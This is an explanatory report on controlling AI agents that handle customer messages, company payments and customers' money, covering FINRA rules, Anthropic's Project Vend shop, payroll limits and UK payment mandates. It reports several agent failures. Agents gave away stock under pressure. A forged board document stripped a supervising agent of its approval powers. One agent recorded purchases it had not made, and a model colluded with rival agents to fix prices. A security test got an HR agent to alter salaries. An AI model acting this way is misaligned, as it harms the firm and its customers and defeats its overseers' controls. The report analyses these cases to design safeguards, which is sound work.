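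Checking incoming messages protects a company from hostile outsiders, but it would not have helped Moffatt, because a reviewer would have passed his innocent question about bereavement fares to the chatbot. It also involves much of the same work and delay as reviewing replies, since a person has to read every message while the sender waits. The arrangement makes sense for Howard, which mainly demonstrates the company's technology and holds information that competitors might want. For an airline or a shop, where the most likely problem is a wrong answer to a sincere question, a reviewer is more useful checking replies before they are sent.

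### What happens when people work from suggested replies

A support team need not become slower when its AI agent may only draft messages. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,000 customer-support workers at a business software company that introduced an AI tool to read each chat and suggest replies in real time. Workers could send, edit or ignore each suggestion. They got the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

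With the tool, workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained most, in both speed and quality. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no tool. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, plausibly because they accepted suggestions that were worse than what they would have written themselves.

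The company in the study began using the tool in 2020, and it ran on a version of GPT-3, which is far weaker than the models available in 2026. Today's drafts should need less editing, so the gain could well be larger. But better drafts may also lead workers to read them less carefully, and no one can tell from the study which effect is larger.

It also compares people who had suggestions with people who had none. An organisation deciding whether to let an agent send replies alone or only draft them needs instead to compare how many wrong promises reach similar customers when the same agent works with and without a reviewer. A company with enough messages could test this on low-risk subjects by sending a random half of the drafts to a clerk for review and having a second person grade replies from both groups.

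### How US brokers sort their messages

American brokers have long had to decide which messages a supervisor must see before they are sent. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, sets the requirements in *2210. Communications with the Public*, which divides written messages by audience. Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 days, a retail communication to more than 25, and an institutional communication only to institutions, such as government bodies and large benefit plans.

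A registered principal, meaning a suitably qualified supervisor, must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. There are exceptions for messages in interactive online forums and for those that neither make a financial recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. The firm supervises these in the same way as correspondence. Applied to some invented messages, the rule works like this:

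| Message | Category | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to one customer about a transfer form | Correspondence | Supervise it; no approval needed before sending |
| Email recommending a fund to 400 customers | Retail communication | Have a principal approve it first |
| Email summarising market news for 400 customers, with no recommendation or promotion | Retail communication, exempt from prior approval | Supervise it like correspondence |
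| Answer posted in a live online forum | Retail communication, exempt from prior approval | Supervise it like correspondence |
| Fund presentation sent only to city governments | Institutional communication | Follow its own written procedures for review by a principal |

FINRA says in its FAQ that a firm needs written procedures for reviewing correspondence. Firms don't have to read every message before sending it, but those that don't must train staff in the procedures, document the training and check that staff follow them. The review must also identify complaints and customers' instructions.

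The general content standards apply to every category, so a broker may not make a false, exaggerated or misleading claim, whether the message goes to one customer or 400. Some narrower standards depend on the category, such as the duty to disclose all material differences when comparing investments, which covers only retail communications. If no principal approved a retail or institutional message in advance, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it.

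Other organisations could copy much of this. Recipients are easy to count before a message goes out, and an error in a mass email does more damage than the same error in a single reply. Deciding whether a message recommends or promotes something takes more judgement, but it helps supervisors focus on the messages most likely to cost a customer money.

### Where AI agents strain the rule

FINRA has said since May 2024 that brokers are as responsible for AI-generated messages as for those written by staff, and that a chatbot's messages can fall into any of three categories, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. These categories are awkward to apply. Suppose a broker's agent describes a fund favourably to 25 customers who ask about it in the same month. Each answer looks like correspondence. If a twenty-sixth customer gets the same text, the text may have become a retail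 communication that a principal should have approved before anyone saw it. An agent also rarely words an answer the same way twice, and the rule's definitions contain no test of how similar two answers must be to count as one communication.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (9 July 2026) acknowledges that prior approval is hard to apply to AI-generated messages, especially given their potential speed and volume. It proposes to let each firm decide which retail communications a principal must approve in advance. A firm would consider how complex the product is, whether the message makes a recommendation, whether it appears tailored to a particular person and who prepared it. For AI-generated messages, the firm could also consider the qualifications of the people who supervise the tool. The general content standards would not change. The notice only requests comments, which closed on 11 September,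 and does not change the rule.

The notice also contains some of the best available figures on how well approval works. Firms have to file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a qualified principal must approve each one before filing. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 messages that firms had filed after first using them, and found that 10%, or roughly 17,000, did not comply with the standards despite having been approved. The figure does not separate missing disclosures from serious falsehoods, and nobody knows how many more messages would have been defective without the principals' review. Still, it suggests that organisations should not assume an approved message is correct.

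New firms did much worse. During their first year, they must file widely distributed messages with FINRA before using them, and 69% of the 1,295 they filed did not comply. FINRA wants to keep this requirement but count the year from a firm's first filing, because many new firms file nothing for months. An organisation could similarly put a new AI agent on probation. A clerk would check every reply for a fixed period, counted from the first real customer rather than installation, and the organisation would then relax the checks on subjects where the agent had done well.

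FINRA's annual oversight report first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 edition, released on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's chapter *GenAI* warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority a user meant to give them. FINRA asks firms to consider where a person should oversee an agent, but lets them decide.

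The regulator followed this with a post by Ruppert, one of its executives, on 27 January 2026 (the date is from InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). The post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists six kinds of agent that brokers are beginning to explore, including conversational agents that answer questions and carry out tasks across several systems. Ruppert cautions that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. The post creates no new requirements.

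The 2027 edition, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests safeguards including narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems that trade, make payments or modify accounts. A broker that did all this would still have to supervise what the agent wrote, because an agent with no access to payments can still tell a customer that the firm will refund a fee.

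## A company's own money: Anthropic's shop and an automated payroll

Long before they had AI agents, companies controlled payments mainly through separation of duties, which means that whoever requests a payment may not approve it. In larger firms, one person adds suppliers to the accounts, another approves invoices, a third releases the money, and a fourth compares the bank statement with the books.

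The rule protects a firm against fraud by its own staff. A purchasing clerk can invent a supplier and write a convincing invoice, but the firm won't pay it until a colleague approves the payment. The rule also catches honest mistakes, because the colleague may remember paying for the same 500 kettles in March.

### One agent in every role

Suppose the invented shop gives an agent access to its email, purchasing system, accounts and bank so that it can handle suppliers' bills. An email that seems to come from the kettle supplier gives new bank details and attaches an invoice for £6,000. The agent updates the supplier's record, finds a matching purchase order, approves the invoice and pays it. When three people did this work, each had a chance to notice something odd, but now the sender only has to fool one model once.

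PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that such an agent can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity. The article describes this as a bigger danger than an agent that makes up figures.

The shop could divide the work among several agents, each with its own login, so that the one that edits supplier records cannot pay anyone. This helps against a stolen login, but agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of false invoices. If their misses are independent, only 1% of false invoices get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% do. Two clerks trained in the same office also make some of the same mistakes, though probably fewer than two copies of one model.

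A human approver has a similar problem if the agent supplies everything the approver sees. The agent might report in its summary that the bank details match the supplier's record, which would be true only because the agent changed the record an hour earlier. The approver needs to see that change, and should phone the supplier on a number the shop had before the email came.

### A shop run by Claude

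In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web for products, email Andon Labs to order stock or ask for help with restocking, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change prices at the checkout. It decided what to sell and for how much. Its prompt told it to make a profit, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and asked it not to order far more than the shop could hold.

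The shop lost money, mostly because of how Claudius set prices. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too, Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. Its biggest loss came from buying a large batch and selling it for less than it had paid. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

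Claudius gave numerous discount codes to staff who asked for them on Slack, then let other customers use those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

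Claudius had no tool for paying suppliers, so it could not have emptied a bank account. But a company can also lose money through prices, discounts and refunds, and a check on outgoing payments covers none of these. Selling a cube for $25 when it cost $40 loses the shop as much as sending $15 to a stranger. A better control would have been a checkout that rejected any price below cost, along with a fixed monthly budget for discounts. Claudius had only instructions to make a profit, and the people it was trying to please were asking for deals that left no profit.

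### Fixed procedures and a supervising agent

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months, when the shop ran on newer models and expanded to New York and London. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering an item. Its inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. A person still had to approve every purchase. As these changes took effect, the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks.

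Fixed procedures were among the changes that helped most. When a customer requested a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic describes this as forcing Claudius to follow procedures, but it did so through the prompt, so the procedures were instructions and not enforced controls. An instruction may be enough to stop an agent from guessing prices, since nobody is trying to persuade it to guess, but discounts are harder to control this way because every customer would like one.

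It is hard to tell how much the procedures contributed on their own, because Anthropic also changed the models and tools in the same period, and staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

The other main change was a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. It set sales targets, told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval and banned prices with a margin below 50%. In principle, this was separation of duties. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the full price of an item. Anthropic doesn't publish the amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the shop saved money overall. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour.

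Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. On its own, this override rate of about 11% might falsely reassure a manager, because Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and, by Anthropic's account, shared many of its blind spots. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful, and Anthropic credits this partly to the clear division of work between it and Claudius. Giving agents different jobs seems to have worked better than having one check the other.

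An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and neither agent saw anything wrong with it. Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, with one side paying the other if the market price moved. A colleague pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Most payment caps would have allowed such a small amount, so only somebody who knew the law, or a rule that sent every new kind of contract to a person, would have stopped it.

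### Approval that customers cannot fake

Anthropic next let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the shop in their newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Seymour did not prevent the losses. Claudius received a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's approval powers, and passed it to Seymour. After some discussion, Seymour accepted the document, and everything in the shop became free again.

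The forgery worked because Seymour's authority depended on text, and anyone who could get text to the agents could try to change it. Approval is much harder to fake if it happens in a separate system the agent cannot operate. Aion, a finance platform, launched an agent in November 2026 that pays bills and follows up on invoices (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aion Launches AI Agent for Business Finance, Banking, Payments, Cards & Credit*). According to AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026), typing "yes" in a chat with this agent doesn't approve anything, and someone with approval rights has to sign in to Aion to release the payment. A forged board resolution might still lead the agent to prepare a payment, but the forger couldn't release it without an approver's login.

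Qonto, a European banking service for businesses, works in a similar way. Its agents fill in the recipient, amount and reference for a transfer, then wait for the customer's final approval. Anthropic, whose model Qonto uses for part of the work, reports in a customer case study that transfers now take half the time. A company can evidently keep the approval step and still save time, because typing in the details took longer than approving them.

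### Andon's shops in 2026

Andon Labs has continued the work with vending machines, a café and a shop. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that its co-founder Lukas Petersson now doubts that people could run the original vending business much better than an AI agent. Petersson has a commercial reason to be optimistic, because in September Andon opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company by itself, with access to email, phone, a browser and banking.

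Lichtenberg also describes a less flattering trial, in which an Andon agent called Vendo bought supplies for a conference while about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to trip it up. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, so this time it was harder to fool than Seymour had been. But under dozens of simultaneous requests it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. A clerk who compared Vendo's notes with the suppliers' confirmations would have found the missing orders earlier. Firms reconcile their books with bank statements to catch such errors, and someone other than the agent should also check its notes.

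In Andon's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna had a budget of $100,000 and a credit card. Sources disagree on how much it may spend without human approval. Moneywise reports that Andon's staff approve significant purchases. The shop's own page, *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved first. Both could be true if only large orders need approval. But an SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that people had to rubber-stamp every decision.

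The same reporter found in September that the budget had fallen to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Requiring approval for large purchases can prevent one terrible order, but the shop can still gradually spend its money on things nobody wants.

Newer models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where each model runs a vending business for a simulated year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. The test scores only the final bank balance, not how the agent made the money. In a related simulation in July 2026, several models ran competing machines on the same street. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell water for at least $2.15 a bottle, then charged $2.14 (Сизов, 2026, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*). Claudius had been too generous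 to its customers, but Sol tried to fix the price they paid. A real company whose agent did this could be prosecuted, and a spending limit would not detect it because the agent spends nothing to fix prices.

### Terminal 3: a payroll with a ceiling

Payroll needs far less judgement than running a shop, because a firm knows in advance whom it has to pay and roughly how much. Terminal 3, the data privacy company, uses this to set tight limits on its payroll agent. Its arrangement, one of IMDA's case studies, works in this order:

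1. The agent receives an authorisation for one pay cycle.
2. The authorisation names the records that the agent may use.
3. It caps expenses.
4. It also sets a ceiling on the total transfer.
5. When the agent runs the payroll, hardware blocks any action outside this scope.
6. A log records the agent's actions.

For example, a hypothetical firm with 40 employees pays $200,000 a month in salaries and usually about $4,000 in expenses, so it sets a ceiling of $206,000 for March. Someone posing as the finance director emails the agent and asks it to pay a new contractor. The payment would fail because the contractor is not in the named records. A request to add a $30,000 bonus for an existing employee would fail because it would exceed the ceiling. The agent could not use the March authorisation in April.

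Unlike Claudius's instructions, these limits are enforced controls, and hardware should be harder to tamper with than a check in the agent's own software.

Smaller errors still get through. If the agent overpays one employee by $1,500, the total stays under $206,000. If it overpays one by $5,000 and underpays another by the same amount, the total doesn't change. The firm can catch these only by comparing each person's pay with the previous month's and asking about every difference.

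The ceiling is also only as reliable as the figure it is based on. If the agent calculates the expected total and a manager copies it into the authorisation, an error that inflates the payment also raises the limit. Whoever sets the ceiling should start from last month's total and add known changes, such as new staff. This separates duties before the payroll runs, because one person sets the limits and the agent works within them. A third party should read the log.

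### Write access to pay records

A payroll agent can follow its authorisation and still pay the wrong salary if someone has changed the record it reads. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports an interview with Pat Casey, chief technology officer of the business software company ServiceNow. He said that in an internal security test, the company got its own human-resources agent to change employees' salaries.

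The agent was not supposed to change salaries, but it had access to a function that could. Anyone who can edit a salary can cause a payment every month until somebody notices. A raise of $200 a month would fit under the invented firm's ceiling and cost $2,400 in a year. Companies might easily overlook such a function because an HR assistant seems unrelated to payments.

Under least privilege, an agent that answers questions about holidays gets only the function for reading leave balances, even if the same tool can also write to the salary file. A company that wants an agent to prepare pay changes can have it queue them for a person, who sees the old and new salary before approving. ServiceNow found its problem by trying to mislead the agent. An ordinary test, with staff asking how many days off they had left, would probably have missed it.

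### How forty small payments get past a $500 cap

Many firms would begin with a cap on each payment. Suppose a company lets an agent pay bills of up to $500 without approval and holds anything larger for review. If a fraudster or a fault in the agent then produces 40 payments of $490, each is under the cap, so $19,600 goes out without anyone approving it.

The company can add further caps, each of which closes one route and holds up some legitimate bills:

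| Cap | What it allows | How $19,600 could still leave | Legitimate work it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment | Any number of $490 payments | 40 payments to one payee in a day | A $620 repair bill |
| $1,000 per payee per month | Two $490 payments to each payee | Two payments to each of 20 payees | The third $450 courier bill in a month |
| $2,500 per day | Five $490 payments a day | Five payments a day for eight days | Four of twelve $300 bills due on the same day |
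| $10,000 per month in total | Twenty $490 payments a month | Only by continuing into the next months | The last bills of a busy December |

With all four caps in place, at most $9,800 can leave in $490 payments in one month. This is still a lot for a small company, but half of what the first cap allowed. The monthly total resets on the first of each month, so an unnoticed fault could cost another $9,800 in February. A company can avoid this by setting the permission to expire, as Terminal 3 does, so that payments stop until somebody renews it.

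The cap per payee is weak by itself because a fraudster can use many names. It becomes much stronger if the agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list and cannot add to it. The company should also count payments by bank account, since one fraudster may open several supplier accounts with the same bank details. Changes to an existing supplier's bank details should need approval too, or a fraudster could take over a name already on the list. The drawback is that a new supplier's first payment has to wait for a person's approval, which can be a problem in an emergency, such as when a flooded office needs a plumber.

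The daily cap is the most annoying limit in normal use, because bills tend to fall due together. Vendo's rush of orders on the night before the conference would also have hit a daily cap, even though the journalists had asked for the goods. The company can reduce the problem by using its past payments to set the cap slightly above the total for its busiest normal day. It can also require approval for payments over the cap instead of refusing them.

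How much the company can lose before anyone notices depends on how often somebody checks the payments. If the daily cap is D, the total cap is T and a person reviews the payments every n days, the most it can lose is the smaller of T and D × n. With caps of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in total, a daily review limits the loss to $2,500 and a review every three days limits it to $7,500. If reviews are four or more days apart, the total cap limits the loss to $10,000. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises the bad payments, which is easier with 40 identical amounts than with 40 plausible ones. It applies to the sum of the payments, whereas the earlier formula for deciding when to review applies to each payment separately.

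The payment tool also has to count pending payments toward the daily cap. If it counts only completed payments and the agent submits 40 at once, it may check each one against a total of zero and approve them all. To prevent this, the tool should reserve the money as soon as it accepts a request. Two agents with separate daily caps of $2,500 can spend $5,000 between them, so the company also needs a shared cap for all its agents.

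Some of these limits are already available as settings. Meow's *Why Every Bank Account Will Be Opened by an AI Agent*, a banking provider's description of its own service, says that agents cannot move money on their own by default. The account holder can allow or forbid each type of bank transfer, and set a limit per transaction and a daily cap for card spending. A company can choose these amounts as it likes when spending its own money, but payments made for customers involve other people's rights.

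## Customers' money: UK rules and signed payment mandates

When a customer's agent orders a coffee machine from the invented shop, the shop and the customer's bank must each decide whether to act on the order, and what proof to require that the customer authorised the agent. A company that lets an agent pay its own bills has chosen the agent, set its limits and agreed to bear the loss from any bad payments, but the shop and the bank have done none of this. They cannot read the agent's instructions, and they may not know that an agent placed the order.

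The Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million transactions initiated by AI agents in one week of February 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *The Mills Review*. Visa and Mastercard are running pilots.

### What the Financial Conduct Authority expects

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British banks, insurers and payment firms treat their customers. It has long said it will not write rules specifically for AI, so firms have to work out how existing rules apply. Between July and November 2026 it published three documents that are relevant to AI agents.

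The first was the Mills Review. The FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His recommendations do not bind the FCA, but it is building them into its current work, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

Mills finds the existing rules sound but expects them to come under strain as people do less of the work. He uses the same five names for the human role as Feng and colleagues, from operator to observer. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named individuals are accountable for their part of a firm and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. Mills thinks this works well as long as a person still makes the decision. When the person only observes, the manager remains accountable but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. If a bank's agent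 moved customers' spare cash between savings accounts 50,000 times a night, no manager could claim to have checked the transfers. The reasonable steps would have to be the limits, tests and alarms the manager set up beforehand.

The second document, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), came out on 19 October, after a committee of MPs had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, where firms test new systems. It covers vulnerable customers and the Consumer Duty (the FCA's requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers), governance and accountability, and operational resilience. According to O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, it also warns firms against relying too heavily on AI providers.

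The third, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November and deals with agents directly. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes it in detail. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the system or bought it. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in normal running and under stress.

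Two hypothetical banks buy the same payment agent from the same vendor. The first can list the payments the agent may release on its own, name the manager who accepted that list, and produce the results of a drill in which staff switched the agent off on a busy Friday. The second has only the vendor's brochure and a contract that promises compliance. Under the FCA's approach, both banks are equally responsible for the agent's payments, but the second is much less able to defend itself.

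The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers' own agents. A firm should work out how to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should then consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities it would take on. The FCA doesn't answer these questions, which leaves each bank to write its own policy.

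### When the maker of an agent needs authorisation

Many customers will get their agents from technology companies that have never dealt with a financial regulator. The FCA has told these companies that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them from needing authorisation, because Parliament decides which activities require it.

Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does. An assistant that lists three savings accounts is giving information. If it opens one of them and moves £5,000 into it, the company behind it may be providing a payment service. Albu lists credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions among the other activities that may need authorisation. A product may also come to need authorisation after launch, when its maker adds a feature. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, notes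 that the personal context a language model uses can make the legal questions harder. A general remark about pensions starts to look like advice when the model has the user's age, salary and debts.

A bank can reasonably ask whether the company behind an agent has the authorisation it needs. The bank then knows whether the company may offer the service, but not whether the customer asked for a particular payment.

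### Consent given days in advance

British payment rules assume that a person approves each payment. The customer starts it, the bank checks the customer's identity, and the money moves. Open banking, which lets other companies see and use a customer's bank account with permission, also relies on a person clicking "approve". That permission is limited in scope and duration, and the customer can withdraw it, but Mills argues that it cannot work for an agent that acts over days or weeks.

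He gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a train from London to Cardiff this evening and book a standard fare. The agent checks the user's diary, works out when they can reach Paddington and pays for the ticket without showing them the final price first. The bank therefore has to check whether the customer gave earlier authority that is still in force and covers this kind of purchase, not just whether the customer approved the payment itself.

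The UK has no register of companies that operate agents and no definition of an agent's identity, so an agent's payment order contains nothing that would let a British bank tell it from an impostor's. Payment companies and business software companies are building separate systems to solve this problem, but Mills finds that these do not work together. A customer who wants to withdraw an agent's authority may have to do it on each platform.

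### What the customer and the shop sign

A mandate is a record of what a customer has authorised an agent to do. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a way of writing and signing these records, with the support of more than 60 payment and technology companies.

The protocol depends on digital signatures. The customer's device holds a secret key and uses it to sign the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the text since. Changing a £300 limit to £800 would make the check fail.

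The protocol's first version had three kinds of mandate:

- **The intent mandate** records what the customer wants and on what conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The customer signs it before leaving the agent to work alone.
- **The cart mandate** records the exact goods and the total price. The shop signs it, which commits the shop to supplying those goods at that price. If the customer is present, the customer signs it too. Otherwise the agent completes it on the strength of the intent mandate.
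- **The payment mandate** goes to the payment network and the bank that issued the card. It shows that an agent took part and whether the customer was present, so that they can judge the risk before approving the payment.

Together, the signed mandates link the customer's request to the payment. In a dispute, the bank can compare what the customer asked for with what the shop sold. With an ordinary card payment, it would know little more than the shop's name and the amount.

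### One coffee machine, at most £300, by 18 December

Suppose a customer wants a particular model of coffee machine as a Christmas present. On 8 December she signs an intent mandate to buy one for no more than £300, including delivery. The mandate expires at the end of 18 December. Her agent watches prices, and on 12 December a shop offers the machine for £289 and signs a cart for that amount. The agent accepts, and the payment goes to her card issuer with the evidence attached.

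Other things could have happened:

| Event | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shop asks for £309 | Rejected | £9 over the cap |
| The shop offers £289 on 19 December | Rejected | The mandate has expired |
| The shop signs for £289, then charges £299 | Rejected | The charge differs from the signed cart |
| The agent buys a second machine on 13 December | Rejected only if somebody keeps count | The customer's signature is still genuine |
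| The agent pays £289 while another shop charges £245 | Accepted | The mandate sets a maximum and does not ask for the lowest price |

The signed cap is enforced only if software at the shop, the network or the bank, not the agent, compares the payment with the mandate and refuses the £309 payment. The mandate should therefore give the cap as a number that this software can check the payment against.

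As the second machine shows, a signature alone is not enough, because a signed mandate is a file and an agent can present the same file twice. Someone has to record that the mandate has been used up, just as a company's payment tool has to add up its agent's payments. Someone also has to record withdrawals. If the customer finds the machine in a local shop on 10 December and withdraws the mandate, her original signature will still pass the check two days later. The bank therefore has to check a current list of withdrawn mandates before every payment.

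The cap can also work against the customer, because a shop that sees the intent mandate learns the most she is willing to pay. It may then quote her £299 for a machine it sells to others for £245. Customers would be better off if a party with nothing to sell held the cap and the shop received only confirmation that its price was acceptable.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature is good evidence of authority because it shows that the holder of the customer's key approved these terms and that the terms have not changed. If the customer later denies having asked for a coffee machine, the signature gives the shop and the bank much better evidence than a log written by the agent. A forged board resolution, like the one that fooled the agents in Anthropic's shop, would fail the check because the forger would not have the key.

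A signed mandate does not prove that the customer herself was holding the phone, though a fingerprint check at signing makes this likely. It also does not prove that she understood the terms. A person who signs a mandate to "manage my bills" for a year has authorised hundreds of payments she has not foreseen. Mills doubts that consent given once is enough for an agent that keeps acting, since the customer may lose money before she notices anything wrong.

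Most importantly, the signature doesn't show whether the agent chose well. In the last row of the table, the agent wasted £44 and every check passed. The checks would also pass if hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to prefer one seller, as long as the price stayed below £300. The cap limits the money lost to a bad choice but doesn't make bad choices less likely. Mills similarly argues that an agent with poor data about what its user wants will competently pursue the wrong objective.

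### Who bears the loss

UK payment law mostly divides payments into authorised and unauthorised. If a thief pays with a stolen card, the payment is unauthorised and the bank must normally refund it. If the customer consented to the payment, it is authorised and the customer normally bears the loss. The largest exception requires banks to reimburse many people who are tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer.

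There is a good argument that a payment above the cap or after the expiry date is unauthorised, because the customer never agreed to it. A payment within the mandate that she would never have made herself is harder to classify. Suppose she had signed a mandate for "a good coffee machine for under £300" and the agent bought one that takes only a discontinued type of capsule. The bank can produce her signature, so the payment looks authorised. No fraudster deceived her, so the rules on scams do not help. But she did not choose that machine, and the law has no category for a purchase made under a customer's general authorisation when no person chose the specific item.

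An existing rule that comes closer lets a customer claim a refund from her bank if she agreed to a card payment without knowing the exact amount, as with a hotel or a hire car, and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. A signed cap makes this claim very hard to sustain, because a customer who agreed to pay up to £300 can hardly call £289 unexpected. The rule also covers only the size of a payment, so it does not help when the agent spends a reasonable sum on the wrong thing.

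The legal gap matters most for the payments that are hardest to reverse. For ordinary goods the damage is often small, because British shoppers can usually cancel an online order within 14 days of delivery. The customer can send the coffee machine back and perhaps lose only the postage. The train ticket to Cardiff is harder to undo, because that right generally doesn't cover transport tickets. A transfer to the wrong savings account, or an investment that has since fallen in value, may be harder still.

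The customer could instead claim against the company that supplied the agent. She cannot sue the agent itself, because AI systems have no legal personality in Britain. The Air Canada ruling does not help her much either, because the airline was held responsible for its own chatbot, whereas this agent was acting for the customer. Her claim would rest on the supplier's terms and on consumer protection law. Mills reports the Law Commission's finding that how well that law works depends on the context, and that it may need reform.

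Even when customers have a good claim, the loss may be too small to justify making it. Suppose one supplier's agent makes a million purchases a year and chooses badly in 1% of them, at an average loss of £15. Customers lose £150,000 in total, but hardly any of the 10,000 people affected will go to court over £15. The supplier therefore has little financial reason to reduce the error rate, although it is the only party that can. This is a good argument for making suppliers pay for faults in their agents, and for the FCA's insistence that some suppliers need authorisation. Stan reports that the FCA wants to ensure consumers get support and redress.

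A sensible division would give each loss to whoever could most easily have prevented it. The bank would pay if it accepted a payment outside the mandate or after the customer had withdrawn it. The supplier would pay if its agent misread a clear mandate. The customer would pay if she regretted a purchase that matched her clear terms. "A good coffee machine" falls between the last two cases, because her instruction was vague and the agent also chose badly. Settling such a dispute fairly would require a record of the options the agent saw and why it rejected the others, but the signed mandates do not contain one.

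### What banks and consumers want

Banks can protect themselves by asking the customer to confirm every step. Mills predicts that firms will do this when they cannot tell who will pay for an outside agent's mistakes. The agent would then find the coffee machine and wait for the customer to approve it, which is safer but defeats much of the purpose of signing a mandate.

UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade association, argued that new rules and guidance on agents should not come prematurely, that industry should help to shape them, and that they should address "specific points of genuine uncertainty". This is a fair warning against a long rulebook for products that barely exist, but liability for payments within a mandate looks like one of those points. If regulators wait, card schemes and technology platforms will settle who is liable in their own terms, over which customers have little say.

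As part of their work on payment regulation, the FCA and the Treasury will consider whether the rules need to change for agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. Mills wants the FCA to lead work on a framework for agents' identity, mandates and liability. He would prefer to develop standards through open finance, the planned extension of open banking to savings, insurance and other products, but concedes that agents may spread faster than the standards develop.

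In research for the Mills Review, one in five UK adults were open to letting AI make financial decisions for them, but they first needed trust, control and access. About 26% trusted general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though few realised that they would have no formal route to compensation if the advice went wrong. The FCA expects AI providers to state such limits clearly and to back the disclaimers with safeguards. A disclaimer alone would do little for someone who already trusts the tool, which is another reason not to make customers bear every loss that the present rules leave unassigned.

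Until the law is clearer, a bank could sort agents' payments by how easily the customer could undo them. It might accept a signed mandate for a modest purchase from an established shop that gives refunds, and require fresh confirmation for a transfer to a new payee, an investment or a loan. In a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the speaker concedes that a person is unlikely to be able to check everything agents do. Customers have more reason to read confirmation requests if the bank sends fewer of them, and only when the money would be hard to recover.

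## Personal data: what an agent may see, keep and pass on

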